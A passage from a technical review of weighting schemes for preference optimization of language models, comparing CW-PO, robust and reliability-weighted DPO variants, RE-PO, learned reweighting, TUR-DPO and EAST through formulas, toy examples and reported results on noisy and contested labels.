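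The scales from this failed prediction still produced better models than no scale. With the prompt-based version, a 1B model beat DPO on 54.44% of the 800 prompts, compared with 50.62% for a constant scale and 55.88% for the scale from the pilots. Because the predicted scales had almost no connection to measured disagreement, this comparison is close to the shuffled control missing from the MallowsPO experiments. The pair-based network's predictions were slightly more accurate, but its scales produced a worse model, which won on 48.25% of the 400 prompts, compared with 56.00% for the prompt-based one.

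## Weighting by a small preference model's confidence: CW-PO

Weighting by votes requires several annotators for every pair. Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization (CW-PO) needs only one human label per pair, and only for a minority of the pairs. A small language model learns from these labels and then labels the remaining pairs. Its confidence sets each pair's weight when a larger model trains on the new labels. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) reports that this usually works better than training the larger model on human labels for the same pairs.

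### How the method works

The idea of a small annotator comes from Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*. They trained a model with 125 million parameters on part of a dataset using DPO, and used its implicit rewards to label the rest. Afzali and colleagues train the annotator as a Bradley-Terry reward model instead, and add a weight:

1. Take a small pretrained model (OPT-125M or Qwen2.5-0.5B), replace its last layer with one that outputs a single score, and train it on 30% of the human-labelled pairs.
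2. Score both responses in each of the other pairs. The response with the higher score becomes the winner, whatever the human annotator chose.
3. Train the larger model on these labels, multiplying each pair's loss by

$$C=2\,(\sigma(g)-0.5)$$

where $g$ is the gap between the two scores. The small model's preference probability for its own winner is $\sigma(g)$, which lies between 0.5 and 1, so $C$ lies between 0 and 1. A gap of 1 gives a weight of 0.46, and a gap of 3 gives 0.91.

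This outside weight has the same form as the agreement weight $|2v-1|$, with the small model's probability in place of the vote share. Using that probability as a soft label would give the same gradient at the start of training, but the paper does not test soft labels.

Suppose the small model assigns the five example pairs the probabilities $p$ used so far. The larger model starts at 0.5 on every pair, so its first push is half the weight. A negative push moves the larger model towards the recorded loser.

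| Pair | v | p | Winner by the small model | CW-PO weight | First push | Agreement weight from votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Canberra) | 1.0 | 0.95 | as recorded | 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.0 |
| B (condolence) | 0.6 | 0.95 | as recorded | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| C (Swahili) | 1.0 | 0.5 | tie | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| D (wrong sum) | 0.1 | 0.05 | reversed | 0.9 | −0.45 | 0.8 |
| E (family duty) | 0.3 | 0.05 | reversed | 0.9 | −0.45 | 0.4 |

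CW-PO corrects the labeling mistake in D. It also reverses the label in E, which reflects a sincere minority view, and gives the reversed label more than twice the weight that the votes would. B gets as much weight as A, although annotators are nearly split on B. C drops out of training because the small model doesn't recognize the word, so the larger model learns nothing from the pair, even if it could have.

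### Results against human labels

Afzali and colleagues used three datasets: Anthropic HH, TL;DR's Reddit summaries, and UltraFeedback Binarized. The paper's tables list the original labels of all three as human, but UltraFeedback Binarized's labels come from GPT-4 scores. The researchers trained the small model on a random 30% of the pairs in each dataset and the larger model on the other 70%. They trained the comparison models on the same 70%, using either the original labels or unweighted labels from Tao and Li's method.

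The main measure is gold reward accuracy, the percentage of test prompts on which a separate reward model scores the trained model's response higher than that of the supervised fine-tuned model from before preference training. The table shows averages over the three datasets. The rDPO loss is a variant of DPO that corrects for an assumed rate of flipped labels, here 10%.

| Small and larger model | Loss | Original labels | Weak labels, unweighted | CW-PO |
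|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M, OPT-13B | DPO | 58.4 | 57.9 | 60.3 |
| OPT-125M, OPT-13B | IPO | 58.3 | 57.9 | 61.5 |
| OPT-125M, OPT-13B | rDPO | 56.3 | 55.5 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-14B | DPO | 73.7 | 74.8 | 75.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-14B | IPO | 74.6 | 73.7 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-14B | rDPO | 73.5 | 74.6 | 77.3 |

Overall, CW-PO averages 69.1, compared with 65.8 for the original labels and 65.7 for unweighted weak labels. The paper describes the gain over the original labels as 5%, which is the relative increase; the absolute gain is 3.3 percentage points. With ordinary DPO, the gain is 1.9 points for both larger models. CW-PO beats the original labels in 17 of the 18 individual comparisons. The exception is TL;DR with OPT-13B and DPO, where CW-PO scores 56.6 and the original labels score 57.0.

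CW-PO's gain over human labels shrinks as the Qwen models grow. On Anthropic HH it falls from 9.9 points at 1.5B parameters to 1.8 at 14B, and on TL;DR from 8.5 to 1.8. The OPT models show no steady trend, and on Anthropic HH the smallest, OPT-1.3B, does worse with CW-PO (69.9) than with human labels (71.5). The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how CW-PO would perform on models much larger than 14B.

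The paper's best-known claim is that CW-PO with 20% of the human labels beats DPO with all of them, based on scores of 70.3 and 69.7 on Anthropic HH. Elsewhere, the paper reports higher scores for DPO with all the human labels on this dataset, 71.9 with OPT-1.3B and 72.7 with Qwen2.5-7B. Compared with these scores, CW-PO with 30% of the labels is 2.0 points lower with OPT-1.3B and 2.5 points higher with Qwen2.5-7B.

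Each result comes from one training run. The paper reports standard deviations of up to 5.3 points, but these measure variation across three parts of the test set, not across training runs.

The comparison with unweighted weak labels also doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting, because the labels differ too. On Anthropic HH, annotators trained by Tao and Li's method agree with human labels on 52–53% of pairs in these experiments, while the Bradley-Terry annotators agree on 63–64%, so some of CW-PO's advantage must come from better labels.

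### Filtering compared with weighting

An earlier experiment in the same paper tests confidence better. Afzali and colleagues labelled the pairs with one small model, then trained the larger model, without weights, on either all the pairs or only those with the highest confidence. They used the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of Anthropic HH, separately and combined. With OPT-1.3B, the top 30% gave an average score of 70.0, compared with 66.7 for all the weak labels and 65.7 for human labels. With Qwen2.5-7B, the top 30% gave 66.9, compared with 60.8 for all the weak labels and 60.4 for human labels. On this measure, the small model's most confident labels are therefore more useful than its full set of labels, even though there are fewer of them.

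The paper then compares this filtering with CW-PO. Over the same three datasets and two models, CW-PO averaged 72.3, the top 30% averaged 68.5 and the top 40% averaged 67.5. CW-PO had the highest score in all six cases. But the two sets of runs seem to differ in more than the method, because their human-label baselines are far apart. These are the scores on the combined dataset:

| Larger model | Human labels, filtering runs | Top 30% | Human labels, weighting runs | CW-PO |
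|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 64.4 | 67.7 | 71.5 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.8 | 71.3 | 71.1 | 75.2 |

Filtering gains 3.3 and 9.5 points over its baseline, while weighting loses 1.6 and gains 4.1 relative to its own. The paper doesn't explain why the baselines differ, so we can't tell from its results which approach is better. Weighting has the practical advantage of needing no cutoff. The best cutoff for filtering varied between datasets, and finding it would require training several models.

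Using Qwen2.5-7B, Afzali and colleagues tried three other ways to turn the score gap $g$ into a weight. The last column gives the average over the same three datasets.

| Weight | g = 0.5 | g = 1 | g = 3 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2(σ(g) − 0.5), used in CW-PO | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 72.7 |
| σ(g) | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 69.4 |
| g, up to a maximum of 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 68.4 |
| 0.2g, up to a maximum of 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 70.1 |

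The mildest weight, $\sigma(g)$, never falls below 0.5, and it did worse than CW-PO's. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found that mild weights worked best when the weights came from votes. However, CW-PO's weight lies between the last two in the table for nearly all gaps, and it scored 4.3 and 2.6 points higher than they did. An intermediate weight could be best, but some of this difference may be chance because these are single runs.

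### How weak labels can beat human ones

The Bradley-Terry annotators agree with held-out human labels on 63% to 69% of pairs. If the goal is to match what humans chose, the human labels are better by definition. If weak labels produce a higher score, the score must measure something other than agreement with human choices.

CW-PO may help by removing label noise. A small model that fits one general pattern to about 21,000 labels will not reproduce most random mistakes, so its labels can be closer than the recorded ones to what human annotators would say on reflection. Consistent with this, the annotator model's accuracy rises only from 62.5% with the 0.5B Qwen model to 65.7% with the 7B model, and it levels off once the model has seen 30–40% of the data. Some of the remaining disagreement probably can't be predicted from the text, but sincere differences between human annotators would produce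 the same plateau as careless labelling.

Weak labels can also score higher than human labels if the small model and the reward model share a preference that annotators only partly share. Suppose annotators chose the more direct answer in 70 of 100 pairs and had good reasons to choose the other answer in the remaining 30. A small model that has learned only to prefer direct answers agrees with them on 70 pairs. If the reward model also prefers direct answers, it agrees with all 100 weak labels but only 70 of the human ones. Training the larger model on the weak labels then raises its reward score while moving it away from what annotators wanted in 30 pairs.

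Some examples fit this explanation. In Tao and Li's data, a user asks which vegetables offer the most health benefits. The human annotator preferred a response that asked what the user meant by health benefits. The small model ranked a response that named kale and broccoli higher, and the reward model also scored it higher, at 6.82 to 3.25. In the CW-PO paper, a user asks how to keep a nature journal. The model trained with CW-PO gives direct advice and scores 15.44, while the supervised fine-tuned model asks four questions and scores −7.88. Many users would prefer the direct answers too, but the scores alone can't show that.

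Tao and Li's small model agreed with the human labels on 60.6% of pairs. On the other pairs, the reward model scored the human choice higher 55.7% of the time, which gives some support to the human labels. Training on the small model's labels still gave an average reward of 4.81 over five random splits of the data, compared with 4.67 for human labels. The reported variances imply a standard error of about 0.23 for this difference, so the small model's labels did about as well as the human ones, but not clearly better.

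The same study shows why inaccurate labels can do so little damage. When the small model and the annotators disagreed, the two responses differed by only 0.36 in average reward, compared with 2.27 when they agreed, so by this measure most of the model's mistakes were minor. Random errors do more harm because they also affect pairs where one response is clearly better. When Tao and Li flipped human labels at random at the same rate, the trained model's reward fell from 4.63 to 3.91, while training on the small model's labels gave 4.84. But a small difference in reward doesn't mean that people are indifferent, since responses that people disagree about can also have similar scores.

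### The reward model as judge

For Anthropic HH and UltraFeedback, the judge is a model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). It has much in common with the small annotators, including the Bradley-Terry loss used to train it. Liu and colleagues trained it on 26 million pairs, mostly of text written by language models. In the larger, automatic stage of selection, they kept a pair without further checks if its label matched an earlier reward model's ranking. The main models in the series match real human votes on 65% to 77% of pairs in one benchmark. Liu and colleagues warn that a single reward model may favour certain types of response and that their labelling procedure may miss minority preferences.

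Afzali and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a judge. Over the same 18 combinations, CW-PO had an average win rate of 70.6%, compared with 66.3% for the original labels. This suggests the result probably isn't specific to one reward model, although GPT-4 may share that model's bias toward certain styles, and no people judged the outputs.

The starting point also complicates the main measure. Each larger model first undergoes supervised fine-tuning on the responses that its training labels mark as winners. If the score compares each model with its own starting point, as the paper's description implies, worse labels could produce a weaker starting point that is easier to beat. One experiment avoids this problem by directly comparing the outputs of two trained Qwen2.5-7B models, one trained with CW-PO and the other on human labels. The reward model scored the CW-PO model's response higher for more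 than half of the prompts in each of four test sets.

### Is the confidence well calibrated?

Afzali and colleagues call $C$ "a well-calibrated confidence score bounded between 0 and 1". The formula keeps $C$ between 0 and 1, but $C$ is well calibrated only if the small model is right as often as its probabilities imply. A model that was nearly certain about every pair would still produce weights between 0 and 1, even if it was often wrong.

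*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends calibrating Bradley-Terry scores before using them as confidence. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measures the calibration of a range of Bradley-Terry reward models on a benchmark. The CW-PO paper plots the distribution of $C$ but does not compare $C$ with accuracy, although the paper has the human labels needed to do so.

If $\sigma(g)$ is calibrated, its average must equal the small model's accuracy. With an accuracy of 63% to 69%, the average weight would then be between 0.26 and 0.38. A higher average would mean that the small model is overconfident.

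In one of the paper's example pairs, the small model's label is the opposite of the human label, with $C=0.9999$. The user wants to avoid paying taxes, and both responses are about downloading something. At this level of confidence, a calibrated model would be wrong about once in 20,000 pairs. One such error in a dataset of tens of thousands of pairs does not prove overconfidence, but it shows that CW-PO can give almost full weight to a choice between two useless responses.

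Even if the model were calibrated, its confidence would not identify contested pairs such as B, because calibration constrains only the average over all pairs with the same $p$. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the confidence of ordinary reward models did not help identify such pairs.

*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) adds that a model calibrated on one set of pairs may not be calibrated on another. Afzali and colleagues tested the small annotator on new pairs that Qwen2.5-3B generated during its own training. On Anthropic HH, the trained model scored 55.1, compared with 85.3 when a separate reward model of about the same size supplied the labels. On TL;DR, the scores were 46.2 and 66.9. Unweighted weak labels did slightly better on Anthropic HH, with 56.3, even though confidence weights should help most here, because the annotator ought to be unsure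 about unfamiliar responses.

### Weighting by the reliability of the answers

The tax example shows that a model can be confident in a comparison even when neither response is worth learning from. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Feedback Alignment*, therefore base the weight on the responses themselves. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that builds a set of outputs with a chosen probability, called the coverage, of including a correct one:

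1. Measure how unusual each response is for the model that wrote it. This can be its negative log probability, or a score based on how rarely the model gives that response when sampled repeatedly.
2. Use 100 calibration examples to find two limits on this score, one for a set with 50% coverage and one for a set with 80% coverage.
3. Multiply the pair's loss by a weight that depends on which sets its two responses belong to. If the coverages serve as the weights, a pair gets 0.5 or 0.8 when both responses belong to the same set, and 0.65 when they belong to different sets.

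The coverage guarantee applies to the whole set, not to each response in it. A set with 80% coverage is larger than one with 50% coverage because it also includes more unusual responses. If the method gives the higher weight to responses that are only in the larger set, it favours less typical responses, which is the opposite of its aim. The guarantee also needs calibration examples with known correct outputs, but a note of condolence has no single correct version.

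Chen, Liu and colleagues tested three models on three datasets, using both DPO and a separate reward model. The weights improved the average score in all 18 cases, by 0.3 to 1.6 points on a scale of 100. AI models supplied the preference labels and GPT-4o judged the results, so the experiments do not show how the method performs when people disagree. On one summarization dataset, the method beat several weights based on uncertainty about the preference. One of these, based on a language model's stated confidence in each preference, did worse than unweighted DPO. The comparison did not include CW-PO, and Chen, Liu and colleagues leave combining the two kinds of uncertainty to future work.

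This method's weight does not depend on which response won, so it keeps the wrong label in D and the minority's label in E, while CW-PO reverses both. With weights between 0.5 and 0.8, C would also keep at least half of its influence, which CW-PO removes.

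## Weights that discount or reverse suspected wrong labels

CW-PO replaces every recorded label with a small model's choice. A more cautious approach keeps the recorded labels and intervenes only where the model being trained contradicts one. It assumes only that a label is probably a mistake when a mostly accurate model confidently contradicts it, so it doesn't require model uncertainty to reveal human disagreement.

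### One flip rate for every pair

The first methods of this kind did not try to find the wrong labels. Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, assumes that a known fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are reversed and trains every pair on a soft label of $1-\varepsilon$. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived an alternative called robust DPO:

$$L=\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

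Averaged over random flips, this loss equals the DPO loss on the true labels. Its push on the margin is $1-p+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$, compared with $1-p-\varepsilon$ in conservative DPO, so each method shifts DPO's push by a constant that is the same for every pair. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, robust DPO's push toward the wrong sum in pair D is 1.08, compared with 0.95 under DPO. Robust DPO also pushes harder on the correctly labelled pairs and relies on them to outweigh the wrong ones, which takes more data. Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that the number of pairs needed grows by a factor of about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10% and 25 at 40%.

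The researchers tested robust DPO on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to determine the true preferences, and reversed 40% of the labels at random. Given the correct flip rate, robust DPO reached an average sentiment score of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. With the flipped labels, DPO reached 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. The researchers had already removed pairs with nearly equal scores.

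### A reliability for each pair

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, estimate a separate reliability $w$ for every pair. It is the probability that the label reports the true preference and not its opposite. If the model gives the recorded winner a preference probability $p$, the probability of seeing the recorded label is

$$w\,p+(1-w)(1-p)=\tfrac12+\left(w-\tfrac12\right)a,\qquad a=2p-1$$

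Here $a$ is the agreement between model and label, which ranges from −1 to 1. The model trains on the pair as in DPO when $w=1$, and as if the label were reversed when $w=0$. When $w=\frac12$, the probability is one half whatever the model predicts, so the pair has no influence.

This $w$ is not an outside weight, because it changes the direction of training as well as the size of the update. The push on the margin is

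$$\frac{w\,p}{w\,p+(1-w)(1-p)}-p$$

The first term is the probability that the label is correct, given $w$ and the model's prediction. For a pair with $p=0.05$, the push is 0.95 at $w=1$, 0.27 at $w=0.9$, 0 at $w=0.5$ and −0.05 at $w=0$. Slight doubt about a label therefore removes most of the pair's influence when the model's prediction contradicts the label.

The method, RW-DPO, fits the reliabilities and the model in turn:

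1. Train with ordinary DPO first, so that the margins carry some information.
2. Divide each margin by a robust measure of the spread of all the margins. Otherwise, the method would flag more and more pairs as the margins grew during training.
3. Compute each pair's $w$ from its scaled margin, using a closed formula.
4. Train the model with these values of $w$, and return to step 2.

### The penalty on low reliability

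Choosing $w$ by likelihood alone would make it useless. The formula is linear in $w$, with slope $a$, so the best value is 1 when $p$ is above one half and 0 when it is below. Every label that contradicted the model's prediction would be reversed, including those of D and E at once, and the model would then train on its own predictions. A model that ranked every pair backwards would also fit the data equally well if every $w$ were replaced by $1-w$.

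Luo and colleagues therefore add a penalty for distrusting a label. With $u=-\log w$, the penalty is

$$P(w)=\begin{cases}\lambda u-\dfrac{u^2}{2\kappa} & \text{if } u\le\kappa\lambda\\[4pt] \dfrac{\kappa\lambda^2}{2} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ are constants that the trainer sets. The penalty is zero at $w=1$ and rises steeply at first, so pairs that the model supports or only mildly contradicts keep a reliability of exactly 1. It then levels off, which gives a complete reversal a finite cost. The mirror-image solution becomes expensive because it would have to pay this cost for most of the dataset. Starting from a DPO fit also keeps training away from it.

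For D and E, reversing the label raises the log likelihood by 2.9. Suppose the spread of the margins is 1, so scaling changes nothing. With the constants from the language model experiment below, the penalty for a reversal is 3.5, which exceeds the gain, and $w$ settles at 0.58. With the constants that Luo and colleagues suggest for correcting obvious errors, the penalty is 1.0, so the method reverses both labels.

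| Pair | p | DPO | Conservative DPO, ε = 0.1 | Robust DPO, ε = 0.1 | RW-DPO, no penalty | RW-DPO, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Canberra) | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C (Swahili) | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | undetermined | 0.50 |
| D (wrong sum) | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.08 | −0.05 | 0.02 |
| E (family duty) | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.08 | −0.05 | 0.02 |

At $p=0.5$, $w$ has no effect on the likelihood, so the data can't determine $w$ for C. The penalty sets it to 1, so the model learns the Swahili word at full strength, whereas CW-PO would drop the pair. D and E get identical treatment, and with the penalty, the model stops learning from both.

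The method fails to separate D from E because the model is overconfident about E. If the model's probabilities matched the vote shares, E would have $p=0.3$ and a margin of −0.847. That is just above the scaled margin of −0.85 at which the method starts to distrust labels in the language model experiment, so E would keep its full influence. D, with $p=0.1$ and a margin of −2.2, would lose most of its influence.

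### What one label can reveal

Even a perfect model could not identify every wrong label. Luo and colleagues consider a trainer who knows the true preference probabilities and has to decide, from one label, whether a pair's annotation was reversed. If the label is as likely to have been reversed as not, the smallest possible error rate is $1/(1+e^{|m|})$, where $m$ is the true margin. This is 5% when 95% of people share the preference and 30% when 70% do, because a reversed label is harder to tell from an ordinary minority vote when opinion is more evenly split.

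Finding every flipped label among $n$ pairs requires a margin of at least about $\log n$ on every pair. For 20,000 pairs that is 9.9, so only about one person in 20,000 could disagree with the majority preference on any pair.

Luo and colleagues also prove that, as the amount of data grows, their method recovers the direction of the true preferences and identifies which clear-cut pairs have flipped labels, even when a fixed share of labels is wrong. The proof assumes that the margin is a linear function of fixed features, that each label is either fully reliable or fully reversed, and that true margins grow faster than $\log n$. It also requires the first DPO fit to point in nearly the right direction. These guarantees don't cover the settings in the language model experiment.

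The last assumption matters most for contested topics. If annotators reverse their labels exactly where caution and directness favour different answers, the flipped labels form a consistent pattern that DPO learns. RW-DPO starts from this fit and stays near it because the wrong labels now agree with the model.

### Results with flipped labels

In simulations of the linear model with 10% to 40% of labels flipped at random, RW-DPO had an average relative error of 0.381 in the estimated preferences, compared with 0.632 for DPO and 0.406 for robust DPO. This measure combines error in the direction of the preferences, which determines how responses are ranked, with error in their strength. The error in direction was 0.378 radians for RW-DPO and 0.383 for DPO, so nearly all of RW-DPO's improvement over DPO came from estimating strength more accurately. Random flips make preferences look weaker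 without systematically changing which response looks better.

RW-DPO was much better at finding errors on easy pairs. When Luo and colleagues flipped only labels with a true preference probability above about 0.97, it flagged 95% of the flips and 0.8% of the correct labels. They used clean validation data to choose the constants for RW-DPO and for the methods they compared it with.

The language model experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs. One comparison method, *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), converts each standardized margin into three shares, for a correct label, a flipped label and a tie, and mixes three losses in those proportions. The table shows win rates against DPO trained on the original labels, judged by a Skywork reward model and averaged over three seeds. Conservative and robust DPO received the true flip rate.

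| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Conservative DPO | not applicable | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Robust DPO | not applicable | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

After two passes through the data, the win rates of RW-DPO and PLC-DPO did not fall as more labels were flipped. After only one pass, RW-DPO's win rate against the same opponent fell from 46.2% with 10% of labels flipped to 31.6% with 30% flipped, because the margins were not yet informative enough.

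Detecting the flipped labels explains little of this success. RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the flipped labels and 11–13% of the others. At a flip rate of 10%, about three quarters of the labels it flagged had not been flipped. Luo and colleagues calculated that PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance, yet it won just as often. Both methods also beat DPO when no flips were added. They may be correcting errors already in UltraFeedback, or helping by limiting updates on pairs that are hard for the model. On held-out pairs with clean labels, both matched the recorded preference slightly less often than DPO did, so better label prediction does not explain their higher win rates.

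An ablation by Cho and colleagues suggests that both reversing and discounting labels works better than discounting alone. On four benchmarks, a Qwen2.5-1.5B model trained with the full method won 59.0% of comparisons with DPO. It won 53.4% when the method only reduced the weight of doubtful pairs, and 51.6% when the method could not reverse labels.

### Reliability shared across labels

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same likelihood, but all labels from one annotator share a reliability $\eta$. As in Huang and colleagues' method, training alternates between estimating the labels and the reliabilities, but the model's predictions replace other annotators' votes. RE-PO uses each label's estimated probability of being correct as a soft label and resets $\eta$ to the average of these probabilities. For a given reliability, the push is the same as in RW-DPO. With $\eta=0.9$,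 the labels of D and E each have a 32% chance of being correct, and their push is 0.27. Sharing $\eta$ makes a separate penalty unnecessary, since one contradicted label hardly changes an average over thousands.

UltraFeedback does not identify annotators, so Cao and colleagues treated all its labels as coming from one annotator. RE-PO raised DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.5% to 35.5% with Mistral-7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% with Llama-3-8B. The size of the Mistral gain depends on tuning, as other values of the starting reliability and of the speed at which $\eta$ changes gave win rates of 30.1% to 33.4%. On MultiPref, where each annotator has a separate $\eta$, Llama-3-8B improved from 36.7% to 41.1%.

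Other researchers have not reproduced gains of this size. Cho and colleagues compared RE-PO with DPO on 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. RE-PO's average win rate was 49.2%, slightly worse than DPO, while their own method averaged 60.5%. They used one fixed recipe for each method, which may not have suited RE-PO.

The proof that RE-PO recovers true reliabilities assumes a perfectly calibrated model. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels.

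### Learning the weighting rule

In July 2026, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, replaced the fixed rule with a small network that learns one. Its inputs are the difference and the sum of the two responses' implicit rewards, and its output is an outside weight between 0 and 1. Earlier methods of this kind trained the network on a set of clean labels. This one uses consistency instead:

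1. Make a trial update of the language model with the current weights.
2. Translate some prompts into Chinese and back into English, leaving the responses unchanged.
3. Keep the pairs on which the updated model's preference probability is at least 0.6 for one of the responses, and check whether it prefers the same response after the translation.
4. Adjust the network so that its weights lead to more consistent preferences, and then make the real update.

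Qu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with 20%, 30% and 40% of labels flipped at random, and GPT-5.1 compared the results with DPO's. On Reddit summaries, the method won about 61% of comparisons at every flip rate. On Anthropic HH dialogues, it won 65%, 74% and 41%. (The last figure is still a clear advantage, because DPO won only 17% and the rest were ties.)

The weights themselves show how well the network recognized the flips.

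| Data | Flip rate | Mean weight, unflipped | Mean weight, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Reddit summaries | 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Anthropic HH | 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Anthropic HH | 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The separation is weaker on the dialogues, even at 20%. This may be because people disagree more about what makes a good dialogue than about what makes a good summary, so the model's predictions also contradict many labels that nobody flipped.

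Learning the rule did not always help. On summaries with 30% of labels flipped, using $p$ itself as the weight won 61.5% of comparisons, compared with 61.1% for the learned weights. On dialogues with the same flip rate, using $p$ did clearly worse (64% against 74%). Consistency is also only limited evidence that a preference is correct. A model that always prefers the longer response will pass the translation check, and so will one that rejects the family-duty answer in E however the user words the question.

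### TUR-DPO and the quality of reasoning

*TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) estimates uncertainty from the reasoning in each response. It breaks the response into a small graph of usually three to six claims, with links showing which claims support which, and repeats this three times with slightly different prompts or sampling settings. The response's uncertainty combines how much the graphs differ with the entropy of a separate verifier's judgment of each claim. If $\bar u$ is the average uncertainty of the two responses, the outside weight is $1.2/(1+\bar u)$, limited to the range from 0.05 to 1. The method also adds a reward for well-supported reasoning to the margin.

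Abas and colleagues randomly flipped labels in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and measured how much of its clean-data win rate each method kept.

| Labels flipped | DPO win rate | Share kept | TUR-DPO win rate | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 100% | 62.8% | 100% |
| 10% | 56.2% | 96% | 60.9% | 97% |
| 20% | 47.6% | 81% | 55.9% | 89% |
| 30% | 42.1% | 72% | 51.3% | 82% |

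Abas and colleagues credit the uncertainty weights with this robustness. But like the entropy scale in MallowsPO, these weights stay the same when a label is flipped, so they cannot identify the flipped pairs. The added reward doesn't directly protect against flipped pairs either, because when the recorded winner has the worse reasoning, the reward lowers the margin inside the loss and so strengthens the push towards that winner. The weights may help by reducing the influence of unclear pairs in general, but the test compares only the full method with DPO, so it does not show which part is responsible.

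Abas and colleagues point out that when a model's own predictions set the weights for its training, the pairs it already favours can gain influence and make it still more confident. RW-DPO, RE-PO, PLC-DPO and the learned weights all use the margins of the model being trained. TUR-DPO's weights are less exposed to this problem because they do not come from the margin.

### Random flips and real disagreement

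Random flips are the easiest errors for these methods to handle. They do not depend on a pair's content, so at a flip rate of 20%, four in five labels on any kind of question are unchanged. The model can learn the right pattern from these and then identify the flipped labels. Real disagreement is concentrated in certain topics and among certain groups of people, where a label that conflicts with the model's prediction often reflects the annotator's actual preference.

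Suppose that annotators accidentally mislabel 5% of all pairs, at random. On 1,000 arithmetic problems where everyone would otherwise agree, a model that has learned arithmetic contradicts 50 labels, all of them wrong. On 1,000 questions like E, where 30% of annotators sincerely prefer the family-duty answer, that answer is the recorded winner in 320 pairs, 285 times because the annotator meant it and 35 times by accident. If the model has learned the majority view and the method reverses every label that contradicts that view, 11% of the reversals correct an error. The other 89% replace an annotator's real opinion with its opposite.

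Luo and colleagues simulated one kind of non-random labeling error by concentrating label flips on pairs with a feature unrelated to the true preference. When the feature had a skewed distribution, the flips changed the direction that DPO learned. RW-DPO reduced the error in direction from 0.28 to 0.24 radians at a flip rate of 10%, but at 40% both methods were off by about 1.02 radians (58 degrees).

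One approach is to model where labeling errors occur. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates the probability that each pair's label is flipped from the length of the responses and their perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a model finds the text. Longer responses are more tiring to compare, so annotators are likely to make more mistakes. But careful answers to moral questions also tend to be long, so a rule based on length could treat sincere disagreement about them as errors caused by fatigue.

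PLC-DPO's tie option is another possible safeguard, because it shrinks a pair's margin without choosing which response is better. When Cho and colleagues checked it against human votes in MultiPref, the average share it assigned to a tie was 0.081 for pairs on which annotators were unanimous, 0.090 for pairs on which they disagreed and 0.100 for pairs that most of them called a tie. The shares rise in the expected order, but the differences are so small that the method treats contested pairs almost the same as settled ones.

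## Giving uncertain examples more weight: EAST

CW-PO gives no weight to a pair on which its small model is undecided. One argument for the opposite rule is that a model has little to learn from a question it always answers correctly, so training could concentrate on questions where its answers vary. EAST, introduced in *Entropy-Based Adaptive Weighting for Self-Training* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), applies this rule to mathematics. It trains a model on its own answers and gives more weight to questions where those answers differ.

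### From sampled answers to a weight

1. Sample 128 answers to each question from the model.
2. Group them by final result, so that two different derivations of 42 belong to the same cluster. Discard the question if none of the answers is correct.
3. Compute the entropy $h$ of the distribution of answers over the clusters.
4. Turn the entropy of question $i$ into a weight:

$$w_i=\frac{h_i^{\,a}}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}h_k^{\,a}}$$

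5. Multiply the question's whole loss by $w_i$. For DPO, a random correct answer is the winner and a random incorrect one is the loser.

The weights average 1, so the overall size of the updates stays about the same. The exponent $a$ sets how sharply the weights differ. Every question gets a weight of 1 when $a=0$, and a negative $a$ gives more weight to questions with lower uncertainty. Unlike the token entropy in MallowsPO, answer-cluster entropy is not affected by differences in wording.

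The example dataset has three questions. The last column shows another weighting that Wang and colleagues tried, in which each question's weight is proportional to its share of wrong answers.

| Question | The 128 answers | Entropy | Weight, a = 1 | Weight, a = 2 | Weight by share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 120 correct, 8 with the same error | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
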